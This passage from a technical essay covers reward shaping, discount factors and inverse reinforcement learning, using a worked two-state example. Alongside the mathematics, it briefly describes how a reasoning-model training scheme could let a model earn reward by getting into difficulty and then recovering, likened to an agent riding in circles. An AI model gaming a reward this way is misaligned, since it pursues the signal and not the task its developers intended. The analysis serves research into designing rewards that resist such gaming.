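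| Φ(A) | Φ(B) | take | idle | advance | Choice at discount factor 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | take |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | take |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | advance |
| 3.6 | 4 | 1 | 3.24 | 3.6 | advance |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.6 | idle |

The third potential is far from the optimal value in both states but still works. The last equals the optimal value in B and is fairly close in A, yet it makes the agent idle forever. With the last potential, the full shaped rewards are −4 for taking, −0.5 for idling, −1.4 for advancing and 0 for collecting. An agent with a discount factor of 0 idles each time it is in A because −0.5 is the highest reward available there. At a discount factor of 0.9, the same rewards lead to the right behaviour, because idling forever gives a discounted total of −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5, whereas advancing and collecting gives −1.4. The bonus makes idling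 look better over a single step, but this error cancels when a far-sighted agent adds up rewards over enough steps.

### Terminal states

The cancellation also depends on how episodes end. If an episode stops after N steps, the bonuses add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term no longer shrinks to zero, and it depends on where and when the episode ends, which the agent can influence.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10. The agent compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it chooses the wrong end state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no bonus for the last step of an episode, but this doesn't solve the problem because the states just before the end can have potentials that differ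 in the same way. The remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another.

In the two-state example, V* meets this condition automatically because the agent earns nothing after the episode ends. A different terminal potential could change which policy is optimal. With a terminal potential of −5 and γ = 0.9, advancing and collecting would be worth 3.6 − 0.81 × 5 = −0.45 before subtracting the starting potential. Idling forever would be worth 0 on the same basis, so the agent would never finish the episode.

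Setting the final potential to 0 preserves the optimal policy for a far-sighted agent but can mislead a short-sighted one. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) examines navigation tasks in which stepping into lava ends the episode. A natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. Halfway to the goal, the potential is −0.5. Stepping into the lava raises it to 0 and earns a bonus of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns at most about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward distinguishes the two outcomes. An agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the next reward, so it would walk into the lava unless the task's reward penalised this immediately.

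### Shaping as a choice of starting values

If shaping at a matching discount factor leaves the optimal policies unchanged, it can only affect how the agent learns them. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) shows its exact effect on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

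Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives the shaping bonus and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a). The other receives no bonus but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both learners always change their estimates by the same amounts. The error that drives each update contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for both learners. The first learner gets these terms from the bonus, and the second gets them from the Φ included in its estimates for the next and current states. The errors are equal at the first update, so the changes are equal, and by induction they remain equal.

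The two sets of estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most learning agents choose actions according to differences between estimates, either by taking the action with the highest estimate or by choosing at random, with higher-estimate actions more likely. Such agents behave identically under both treatments, so the designer of a problem with a modest number of states could set the starting values instead of changing the reward.

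Suppose the starting estimates are 0 and the potential is V*. The equivalent unshaped learner begins in A with an estimate of 3.6 for all three actions, which matches the value of A but doesn't show which action is best. If each update completely replaces the old estimate, trying each action once is enough to show that advancing is best, because its estimate stays at 3.6 while taking drops to 1 and idling drops to 3.24. V* doesn't always make learning this easy, and Wiewiora warns that a poor potential can slow learning, since Q-learning can take exponentially long to find a goal when its starting estimates are too low.

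The equivalence no longer holds when the agent's discount factor is 0. An unshaped learner then moves its estimates towards r alone, so its initial values fade and it ends up taking the reward of 1 in A. The learner with the bonus receives γV*(s′) − V*(s) at every step, so its estimates end up at A*. Shaping therefore changes the agent's objective permanently, rather than giving it a head start on the same objective as it does when the discount factors match.

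### Approximate values and intermediate discount factors

A designer rarely knows V* exactly. With an approximate potential, the designer can lower the agent's discount factor only part of the way to zero, so that the agent's foresight corrects some of the errors. In the two-state example without shaping, the agent needs a discount factor above 0.25 to advance. With potentials of 0 for A and 1 for B, computed at 0.9, advancing is worth 0.9 + 3γ′ to an agent with discount factor γ′. That exceeds 1 when γ′ is above 1/30, even though the potential understates the value of B by three quarters. A bad potential can make the agent need a higher discount factor than it would without shaping. With 5 for A and 4 for B, the agent idles until its discount factor exceeds 9/14, or about 0.64.

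The training method of Cheng and colleagues, which multiplies the discount factor by λ and fills in the missing value with a guess h, belongs here. Once the constant term in each state is accounted for, it is the same as shaping with h at γ and then solving at λγ. They split the loss of any resulting policy into two parts. The regret is the loss from solving the reshaped problem imperfectly, and the bias is the loss from solving the reshaped problem instead of the original one. If h is within ε of V* in every state, possibly after adding a constant to h, then

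bias ≤ ((1 − λγ) / (1 − γ))² ε

At γ = 0.9, this bound allows a loss of up to 100ε when λ = 0, about 30ε when λ = 0.5 and about 2ε when λ = 0.95. It is not tight at λ = 1, where it still allows a loss of ε even though the reshaped problem is the original one and the bias is zero.

The direction of the errors matters too. Cheng and colleagues call a guess "improvable" if, in every state, one-step lookahead finds an action worth at least as much as the guess for that state. For such guesses they obtain a smaller bound, which depends only on how far h understates the values of the states that an optimal policy visits. The potential that made the agent idle is not improvable, because it assigns 5 to A while the best lookahead value there is 4.5. Improvable guesses are safer, but they can still fail with a discount factor of 0. In the example, a potential of 0 everywhere is improvable, and the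 short-sighted agent still takes the reward of 1.

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, shorten the horizon differently, by having the agent optimise the shaped reward over only the next k steps. With V* as the potential, k = 1 is enough for optimal behaviour. For a potential that is off by ε, they construct a problem in which the one-step agent loses at least on the order of γε / (1 − γ). For k above 1, they prove that the loss is at most on the order of γᵏε / (1 − γᵏ). At γ = 0.9, ignoring constant factors, these bounds are 9ε for one step, 1.4ε for five steps and 0.5ε for ten. Longer lookahead helps because the agent observes k real rewards and relies on the potential only for what follows, with a weight of γᵏ. They also note a related result in Ng's 2003 dissertation, that the designer can lower the discount factor after shaping without losing much if the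 potential is close to V*.

Experiments suggest that the benefit often comes from lowering the discount factor. On simulated robots, Cheng and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm did worse with potential-based shaping at the original discount factor than with no shaping, while their own method learned faster. They attribute this partly to the change in the scale of the rewards and partly to the algorithm still looking as far ahead as before, although ordinary shaping makes this unnecessary. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes a robotics study that lowered the discount factor to 0 and trained directly on hardware. In its main case study, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the potential was a value function obtained in simulation. When that value function was too inaccurate, the researchers had to raise the discount factor.

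### Rewarding reasoning steps by the change in value

Similar rewards are now used to train language models to solve mathematics problems. The model writes out its reasoning, and a checker rewards it only if the final answer is correct. The value of an unfinished solution is then the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there. Without discounting, the change in this probability over a step is the step's advantage, because the checker gives no reward before the final answer.

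Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, cut each solution into segments and estimate the potential at each boundary by making the model answer immediately several times and counting how often it is right. Each segment's training signal is the outcome of the whole solution plus 0.3 times

γΦ(next boundary) − Φ(current boundary)

Here γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A short segment that raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 has a difference of 0.1, but a segment long enough to bring γ down to 0.9 has a difference of only 0.04 for the same increase, so training favours shorter segments. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, this raised the average accuracy of the model Qwen3-4B on five mathematics benchmarks from 74.4% to 77.5% and cut the average length of its solutions from 9,650 tokens to 7,404. Two smaller models also improved.

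Ai and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method, MRT, which compares the final outcome with the potential at the current boundary and leaves out the potential at the next one. They argue that under MRT a model can earn reward by getting into difficulty and then recovering, much as the bicycle agent earned reward by riding in circles.

Differences in value can also be uninformative. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards each reasoning step according to the change in average accuracy, but finds that accuracy often stays the same over many steps, so most steps get a reward of zero. The method therefore looks a limited number of steps ahead for a significant change and gives the current step a discounted share of it.

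Although these methods borrow the formula for potential-based shaping, the shaping theorem doesn't explain why they work. SHAPE doesn't count the value differences of later segments towards the credit for earlier ones, so the potentials are never summed and can't cancel. Ai and colleagues also depart from the theorem by letting γ depend on length, because they want to change which solutions the model prefers. They prove instead that a correct solution always earns more in total than an incorrect one. In *PGPO*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents on household and shopping tasks and credit each action with a one-step difference in potential. They describe this as a training signal rather than a reward transformation that preserves optimal policies. Their potential for a situation is the average return over all visits to it in a batch of attempts. An agent that opens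 the right cabinet but fails later can therefore still get credit for opening it, if other attempts succeeded from there.

Both methods estimate how well the current model would do from each point, which can be far below V*. In the two-state example, if the agent always left B without collecting the 4, B's estimated value would be 0, and the difference in potential would count against going to B. The signal would favour going to B only after the agent had learned to collect the 4.

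## Rewards constructed from a policy's behaviour

A designer needs to know the original reward to compute Q* or V*. Without knowing it, a designer can still make a policy optimal for a short-sighted agent by observing what the policy does in each state and rewarding the agent for doing the same.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes using it to learn a skill from an expert or to find out what a natural system is optimising. Any reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour may be good enough for the first use, but the second requires the reward the system actually has, which is much harder to establish.

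### When a policy is optimal

Ng and Russell characterise all the rewards that make a known policy π optimal. In their condition, the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives it from the Bellman equation. A policy is optimal if the agent can never do better by taking a different action for one step and then returning to the policy. The agent receives R(s) whichever action it takes, so only the expected value of the next state matters:

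Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

for every state s and action a. The values satisfy V^π = R + γP^πV^π, where P^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π, so V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹R. Substituting this gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P^π − Pₐ)(I − γP^π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every action a. Here Pₐ holds the transition probabilities for an agent that takes a everywhere, and the inequality must hold in each state.

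In the earlier example with two routes, one through U1 and U2 and the other through D1 and D2, going up is optimal when

R(U1) + γR(U2) ≥ R(D1) + γR(D2)

An observer who sees the agent go up learns that this inequality holds, but what it implies about R depends on γ. If the agent cares only about the next state's reward, the inequality reduces to R(U1) ≥ R(D1), and the observer learns nothing about the rewards of U2 or D2.

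Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies the condition, because it makes both sides of every comparison equal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves behaviour unchanged, and that two quite different rewards can both make the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell call this multiplicity of solutions degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible, which leads to an optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. They present this as a heuristic, and an agent's actual reward may well separate its policy from the alternatives only narrowly.

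### Rewarding whatever the policy does

A reward on actions can single out any policy, which a reward on states cannot always do, as an earlier example showed. The simplest such reward is the indicator reward, which is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for every other action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use it to show that any deterministic policy is greedy for some reward. In each state, only π's action has reward 1, so an agent with a discount factor of 0 takes it.

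The same reward works at every other discount factor below 1 if the interaction never ends. No agent can earn more than 1 per step, so no return can exceed 1 / (1 − γ). π earns this maximum from every state. Any policy that sometimes chooses differently loses some reward when it does and can't make up the loss later.

If episodes can end, the agent may have a reason to prolong them. Suppose π takes the reward in A and so ends the episode, while advancing leads through two more states where the agent could earn an indicator reward of 1 each. At γ = 0.9, advancing is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is more than the 1 for following π. Subtracting 1 from every indicator reward removes this incentive, because the agent then gets 0 for following π and −1 for deviating. As with A*, the highest value in every state is 0, so π is the only optimal policy at every discount factor from 0 to 1, whether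 or not episodes end.

The construction works equally well for a bad policy. In the two-state example, an agent that advances from A and then leaves B without collecting the 4 gets a return of 0 under the original rewards, which is the lowest possible. The table shows the original indicator reward, which is enough in this example.

| State | Action | Original reward | Indicator reward | Q* for the indicator reward at γ = 0.9 |
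|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | idle | 0 | 0 | 1.71 |
| A | advance | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| B | collect | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | leave | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A short-sighted agent compares the indicator rewards and a far-sighted agent compares the values in the last column. Both advance and then leave. An observer who sees this behaviour can't tell whether the agent is far-sighted, or whether it is making a mistake.

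The size of the bonus must not vary too much between states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, remark that any positive reward for the observed action works if the other actions get 0. That is true at a discount factor of 0 but can fail at higher ones. Suppose the policy is to take in state A and leave in state B, and the bonuses are 1 and 10. An agent with γ = 0.9 then advances from A instead of taking, because reaching the larger bonus is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the bonus of 1 for taking.

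Armstrong and Mindermann study a wider ambiguity. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner" that turns the reward into a policy and includes any biases the person has. A greedy planner with the indicator reward produces π, and so does a planner that minimises immediate reward with the negated indicator reward. A planner that ignores the reward and always follows π is compatible with any reward. An assistant given only the person's policy therefore cannot rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

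### Randomised policies

An ordinary reward can't make a randomised policy the only optimal one. If mixing two actions is optimal, then always choosing either one is also optimal. Researchers often address this by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for being unpredictable. At each step, the agent receives an extra −λ log π(a | s), which is larger for less likely actions. The positive number λ sets the size of the bonus.

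With this bonus, the reward λ log π(a | s) makes π the unique optimum at a discount factor of 0, provided that π gives every action a positive probability. To see this, suppose the agent chooses each action with probability m(a) instead. Its expected reward, including the bonus, is

λ Σ m(a) log( π(a | s) / m(a) )

The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so this is at most λ log 1 = 0. It equals 0 only if m and π are the same. Suppose that in A the policy takes with probability 0.7, idles with 0.1 and advances with 0.2. With λ = 1, the rewards are about −0.36, −2.30 and −1.61. Always taking earns about −0.36, choosing uniformly at random earns about −0.32, and following the policy earns 0.

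The highest value in every state is again 0, so the log-policy reward makes π the unique optimum at every discount factor below 1.

Cao and colleagues show how all the other compatible rewards relate to this one. For a given policy, γ and λ, choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward that makes π optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

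Setting v to 0 everywhere gives the log-policy reward. Other choices add potential-based shaping with −v as the potential. v can be chosen freely because a policy contains less information than a reward. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but a policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining n numbers are the values of the states.

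For example, suppose the agent above leaves B with probability 0.9 and collects with probability 0.1. Let v be 0 in A and 10 in B, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The reward for advancing falls from −1.61 to −10.61, while the rewards in B rise by 10, to 7.70 for collecting and 9.89 for leaving. The agent still advances with probability 0.2, because the value of B makes up for the lower reward. At a discount factor of 0, an agent with these rewards would advance only about three times in 100,000. The log-policy reward gives a probability of 0.2 at both discount factors.

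Cao and colleagues suggest that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly treat the observed agent as myopic. These methods assume that the probability of a whole sequence of actions grows exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues compare this assumption with their own formula and conclude that it amounts to assuming a constant value function. That conclusion seems too strong in general, because the methods' assumption makes an action more likely if it leads to better continuations, even when its immediate reward is the same as that of the alternatives.

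### How this differs from folding in long-run value

A folded reward is one that includes long-run value, such as Q* or A*, so it shows how much of that value each mistake loses. The indicator reward can be constructed from the policy's choices alone and is the same for every mistake. The table compares them for the optimal policy in the two-state example, using the version of the indicator reward with values 0 and −1. It also shows what happens if the reward for collecting is 40 instead of 4.

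| State | Action | A* if collecting pays 4 | A* if collecting pays 40 | Indicator reward in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take | −2.6 | −35 | −1 |
| A | idle | −0.36 | −3.6 | −1 |
| A | advance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | collect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | leave | −4 | −40 | −1 |

The optimal policy is the same in both cases, so nobody could learn from it whether B contains 4 or 40.

An agent's policy reveals more about its reward if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse "Boltzmann-rational" agents, which choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), so they make large mistakes less often than small ones. With β = 1 and the original rewards, such an agent in A advances about 56% of the time, idles 39% and takes 4%. The logarithms of these probabilities differ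 by the same amounts as the Q* values, so an observer who knows β can calculate the advantages of −0.36 and −2.6. For this agent, the log-policy reward is a folded reward up to a scale factor and a constant in each state. Skalse and Abate prove that the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent determines its reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that average out over the possible next states. An optimal policy determines much less about the reward. Except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, there are always rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently.

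Every policy that is optimal for a far-sighted agent is also greedy, meaning optimal for an agent with a discount factor of 0, if the reward is the far-sighted agent's Q*. More generally, every policy is greedy for some reward, even a policy that nobody would choose for its consequences. The indicator reward proves this for deterministic policies. A constant reward proves it for randomised policies, but makes every other policy greedy too. The log-policy reward with an entropy bonus makes a randomised policy the only optimal one, provided that the policy gives every action a positive probability.

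If every policy is greedy for some reward, then so are the policies of far-sighted agents. But the indicator reward also makes every deterministic policy optimal at γ = 0.9, so finding a reward that makes a policy optimal doesn't distinguish short-sighted agents from far-sighted ones. A claim about an agent's discount factor rules out behaviour only if it is combined with a restriction on the agent's reward.

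### When the observer has the discounting wrong

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can exclude the true reward. Suppose the Boltzmann-rational agent above has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes it is 0. The observer will conclude that the reward for taking is 2.6 lower than the reward for advancing, when it is actually 1 higher. With the correct discount factor, the candidates include the true reward, but they also include A*, in which the reward for taking is 2.6 lower, so the observer still cannot tell which reward the agent has.

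Even a tiny error in the discount factor can matter. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* by moving reward between an earlier and a later step. In the two-state example, we can subtract 270 from the reward for advancing and add 300 to both rewards in B. At γ = 0.9 the changes cancel, because 0.9 × 300 = 270, and advancing is still worth −270 + 0.9 × 304 = 3.6. An observer watching an optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent with that discount factor cannot distinguish these rewards from the original ones. At γ = 0.89, advancing is worth only 0.56, compared with 3.56 under the original rewards, so the best action is to take the 1.

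Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in every environment where actions affect the next state. If the assumed and actual discount factors differ, even slightly, the inferred reward can be at least about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward. This matters for inferring human preferences because estimates of how people discount vary widely. But the theorem describes the worst case, and the required rewards become more extreme as the discount factors get closer. At a discount factor of 0.89, changing the optimal policy in the example requires a shift of more than 256 in B, where the original rewards were 4 and 0. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid such cases, although the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

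Observing agents with different discount factors can also help identify a reward. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward, different known discount factors and an entropy bonus. Each agent's policy gives an equation for every state and action. Subtracting one agent's equations from the other's removes the shared reward, leaving only the two value functions unknown. If the agents' actions affect the transitions in sufficiently varied ways, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the harder case in which the discount factors are unknown. In its experiments, when there were enough experts with different discount factors, only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any shared reward.

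People may not have a constant discount factor, and behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting often describes them better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1 / (1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 at the next step and enjoying the benefits gives 30 at the step after. With k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

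There are several ways to act on such preferences. A "resolute" agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A "naïve" agent buys the membership and then goes home, because it doesn't anticipate its change of mind. A "sophisticated" agent anticipates the change and never buys the membership. Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each agent, similar to the Boltzmann-rational one, and ask what an observer could learn from complete knowledge of its policy. Suppose that episodes have a bounded length and actions affect which non-terminal state comes next. If the weight of a reward one step away, relative to an immediate one, differs from γ, then every reward has an alternative that produces the same observed policy but has different optimal policies at γ. With k = 1 this relative weight is 1/2, so knowing the agent's policy isn't enough to determine what would be optimal for it at γ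 = 0.9.

The indicator reward can still rationalise the naïve agent's behaviour. It gives 0 for buying the membership and for going home afterwards, and −1 for the alternatives. An agent with a discount factor of 0 will buy the membership and go home without exercising, and it will never change its mind.

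## What happens to the ranking of policies and to small errors

Two problems can have the same optimal policies and share little else, as the indicator reward shows. Replacing the reward with Q* and setting the discount factor to 0 preserves each state's optimal value as well as the optimal policies. The gap between the best reward in a state and the reward for any other action still equals the value lost by choosing that action once and then acting optimally. In A, this loss is 0.36 for idling and 2.6 for taking.

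This holds only for a single mistake, because advancing has a folded reward of 3.6 even for an agent that always leaves B without collecting the 4.

### How the other policies rank

The two-state example has six deterministic policies. The table gives their values under the original rewards at a discount factor of 0.9 and under the folded rewards (Q*) at a discount factor of 0.

| Choice in A | Choice in B | Original value from A | Original value from B | Folded value from A | Folded value from B |
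|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| advance | collect | 3.6 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| take | collect | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| take | leave | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| idle | collect | 0 | 4 | 3.24 | 4 |
| idle | leave | 0 | 0 | 3.24 | 0 |
| advance | leave | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |

An agent that starts in A and takes gets 1, while one that advances and then leaves gets 0. In the folded problem, these policies score 1 and 3.6, so the second ties with the optimal policy despite earning nothing. Idling forever also earns nothing but scores 3.24. Taking is the second-best policy from A in the original problem, but it ranks last in the folded one.

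These reversals matter only when the agent fails to find an optimal policy, which can happen if its neural network is too small to represent one or training stops too early. The designer then has to choose among imperfect policies, and the zero-discount score can rank a worse one above a better one.

### Weighting the states

At a discount factor of 0, a policy's value from A depends only on its choice in A. To compare whole policies, the designer has to combine their values from different states. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) notes that comparing policies state by state gives only a partial order, since one policy may be better from some states and worse from others. An optimal policy is best from every state, so the designer can identify it without weighting the states. If the agent cannot represent that policy, there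 may be no best available policy until the designer decides how much each state counts.

Consider a policy that advances and leaves, and another that takes and collects. Under the original rewards, taking and collecting is better from both states, by 1 from A and by 4 from B. Under the folded rewards it is worse from A and better from B. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the zero-discount scores are

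advance and leave: 3.6w

take and collect: w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 3w

Advancing and leaving scores higher when w exceeds 4/6.6, or about 61%, although it earns nothing from either state.

Giving A less weight corrects this comparison but not all the others. Suppose two policies both collect in B, but one idles in A and the other takes. If A has weight w, idling scores 2.24w higher under the folded rewards, while taking scores w higher under the original rewards, so the order is wrong whenever A has any weight. If A has none, the choice in A doesn't affect the objective, and the optimal policy ties with policies that idle or take there.

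No reward, combined with any fixed weights, reproduces the original ranking of policies from A at a discount factor of 0. With fixed weights, a policy's zero-discount score is a sum with one contribution for its choice in each state. The contribution from A can be higher for advancing or for taking, but it can't depend on what the agent does in B. Under the original rewards, however, advancing is better than taking if the agent will collect in B and worse if it will leave.

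Naik and colleagues also consider weighting each state by the share of time the agent spends there in the long run, which depends on the policy. In tasks that never end, the discount factor γ then doesn't affect the ranking of policies, because the weighted average of the discounted values, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the agent's average reward per step for any γ. Even a score with γ = 0 can reflect long-run consequences, since the weights depend on where the policy leads. But an agent that picks the highest immediate reward in each state ignores how its choice changes the weights, so in general it doesn't maximise this average.

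### The performance difference lemma

A policy's true loss is a sum of one-step losses. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for any pair of policies, in a result now known as the performance difference lemma. When one of the policies is optimal, the lemma becomes

V^π(s₀) − V*(s₀) = E[ A*(s₀, a₀) + γA*(s₁, a₁) + γ²A*(s₂, a₂) + … ]

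where the states and actions are those that π itself produces. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, which changes the scale but not the content.

To derive the lemma, write each advantage as the expected value of

rₜ + γV*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

In the discounted sum, the later optimal values cancel, as the potentials do in the shaping theorem, leaving the return of π minus V*(s₀).

For policies that start in A, the lemma gives:

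| Policy | A* at the first step | Discounted A* at later steps | Total | Original value minus 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| advance, collect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| take | −2.6 | 0 | −2.6 | 1 − 3.6 |
| idle forever | −0.36 | −3.24 | −3.6 | 0 − 3.6 |
| advance, leave | 0 | 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6 | −3.6 | 0 − 3.6 |

An agent that receives A* and keeps the original discount factor therefore ranks every policy correctly from every state. The later terms have to be values of A*, because a sum of Q* values would count the same future rewards repeatedly. An agent with a discount factor of 0 uses only the first-step column, so it ranks advancing and then leaving equal to the optimal policy, and taking last. The reward still includes the penalty of −4 for leaving B, but the penalty doesn't affect this agent's score from A.

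Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank all policies identically at a given discount factor exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential-based shaping at that discount factor, multiplication by a positive number, and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave each action's expected reward unchanged. A* meets this condition because it is the original reward shaped with V* and averaged over the next state.

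The lemma also shows how a zero-discount objective would have to weight the states. The discounted sum of A* equals 1/(1 − γ) times a weighted average of A*, where each state's weight is 1 − γ times the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it. These weights depend on the policy, so calculating them requires working out which states the policy leads to.

With fixed weights, the designer can still bound the true loss. If a policy's average one-step loss is ε under the fixed weights, and its own weights are at most c times the fixed ones in every state, then its true loss is at most cε / (1 − γ). For example, if A and B each have a weight of one half, a policy that idles in A and collects in B has an average one-step loss of 0.18. When it starts in A it stays there, so its own weight on A is 1 and c is 2. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 2 × 0.18 / 0.1 = 3.6, which is exactly what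 the policy loses. The bound is useless if the fixed weights leave out a state where the policy spends time.

Kakade and Langford describe a similar mismatch that arises during learning. They measure how much each action would improve on the current policy. By the lemma, an optimal policy's return exceeds the current policy's by the discounted sum of these improvements over the states that the optimal policy visits, which the current policy may rarely reach. For example, suppose the agent collects in A and would leave B if it got there. Changing only its action in A would reduce its return from 1 to 0, and changing only its action in B would have no effect because the agent never gets there. Advancing from A and then collecting in B would add −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, which is the full difference between the current and optimal returns. Kakade and Langford therefore train the agent from a more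 even spread of starting states, ideally chosen with some knowledge of where good policies go.

### A set of acceptable policies or an order over policies

Whether losing the ranking matters depends on what the designer wanted the reward to express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish tasks that specify a set of acceptable policies from tasks that specify an order over policies. They illustrate the difference with a small grid with a goal and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, it doesn't distinguish between an agent that walks straight into the fire and one that never moves, so a designer who considers the fire worse than staying still needs to specify an order.

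In these terms, using Q* as the reward with a discount of zero preserves the task "follow an optimal policy" but not the order of the remaining policies. Even that task is preserved only if policies are judged at every state, whereas Abel and colleagues judge them only by their value from a starting state.

Abel and colleagues also consider sets whose members can differ in value, as long as each is better than every policy outside the set. For example, a designer might accept any policy that earns at least 1 from A. These policies either advance in A and collect in B, or take in A and do anything in B. The original rewards rank them above all the others. The folded rewards don't, because they rank advancing and leaving, which is outside the set, above taking and leaving, which is in it.

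Abel and colleagues prove that ordinary rewards cannot express some tasks of both types, including some orders, whatever the discount factor. But the original rewards express the order in the two-state example at a discount factor of 0.9, so that order is lost because the discount factor changes to zero.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a designer who only has to preserve the optimal policies can choose any new optimal values for the states, adjust the rewards of the optimal actions to match, and then penalise every other action by any positive amount. In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, the rewards could be 0 for advancing and collecting, −0.1 for idling, −10 for taking and −1 for leaving. The optimal policy is unchanged, but idling forever is now worth −1 and taking is worth −10. Changing the rewards can therefore preserve the optimal policies but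 reverse the order of others, even when the discount factor stays the same.

Adding the same bonus to every possible reward is much more restrictive. Jenner and colleagues prove that if a bonus preserves the optimal policies for every original reward in a given environment, it also preserves the whole ranking of policies. Their proof adds the bonus to a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for that reward and must remain so, which means the bonus gives all policies the same return. Adding it to any other reward therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount. The result doesn't apply to the change from r to Q*, because the amount added depends on the original reward and the discount factor also changes.

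### Changing the discount factor only part of the way

The ranking of policies can change well before the discount factor reaches 0. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that the formula for converting a state reward from one positive discount factor to another is guaranteed to preserve only which policies are optimal, and gives an example in which the ranking of the other policies changes.

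The same thing happens with the corresponding formula for rewards on actions. At a new discount factor γ′, the rewards in the two-state example are 4(0.9 − γ′) for advancing and 3.6(0.9 − γ′) for idling. Idling forever is worth 3.6(0.9 − γ′) / (1 − γ′), which exceeds the value of 1 for taking when γ′ is below about 0.86. Advancing and leaving is worth more than taking when γ′ is below 0.65. As the designer moves more of the future into the reward, the agent gets more credit for good behaviour that it may never carry out.

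A different choice of rewards can sometimes avoid this. At γ′ = 0.45, the designer could keep the original rewards in A and raise the reward for collecting from 4 to 8. Advancing and collecting would still be worth 3.6 from A, taking would be worth 1, and the remaining policies would be worth 0. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* leaves open whether some general transformation preserves the whole order between positive discount factors. No such transformation exists for a discount factor of 0, at least with rewards on actions and fixed weights, as the comparison of advancing and taking has shown.

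### A parallel result in decision theory

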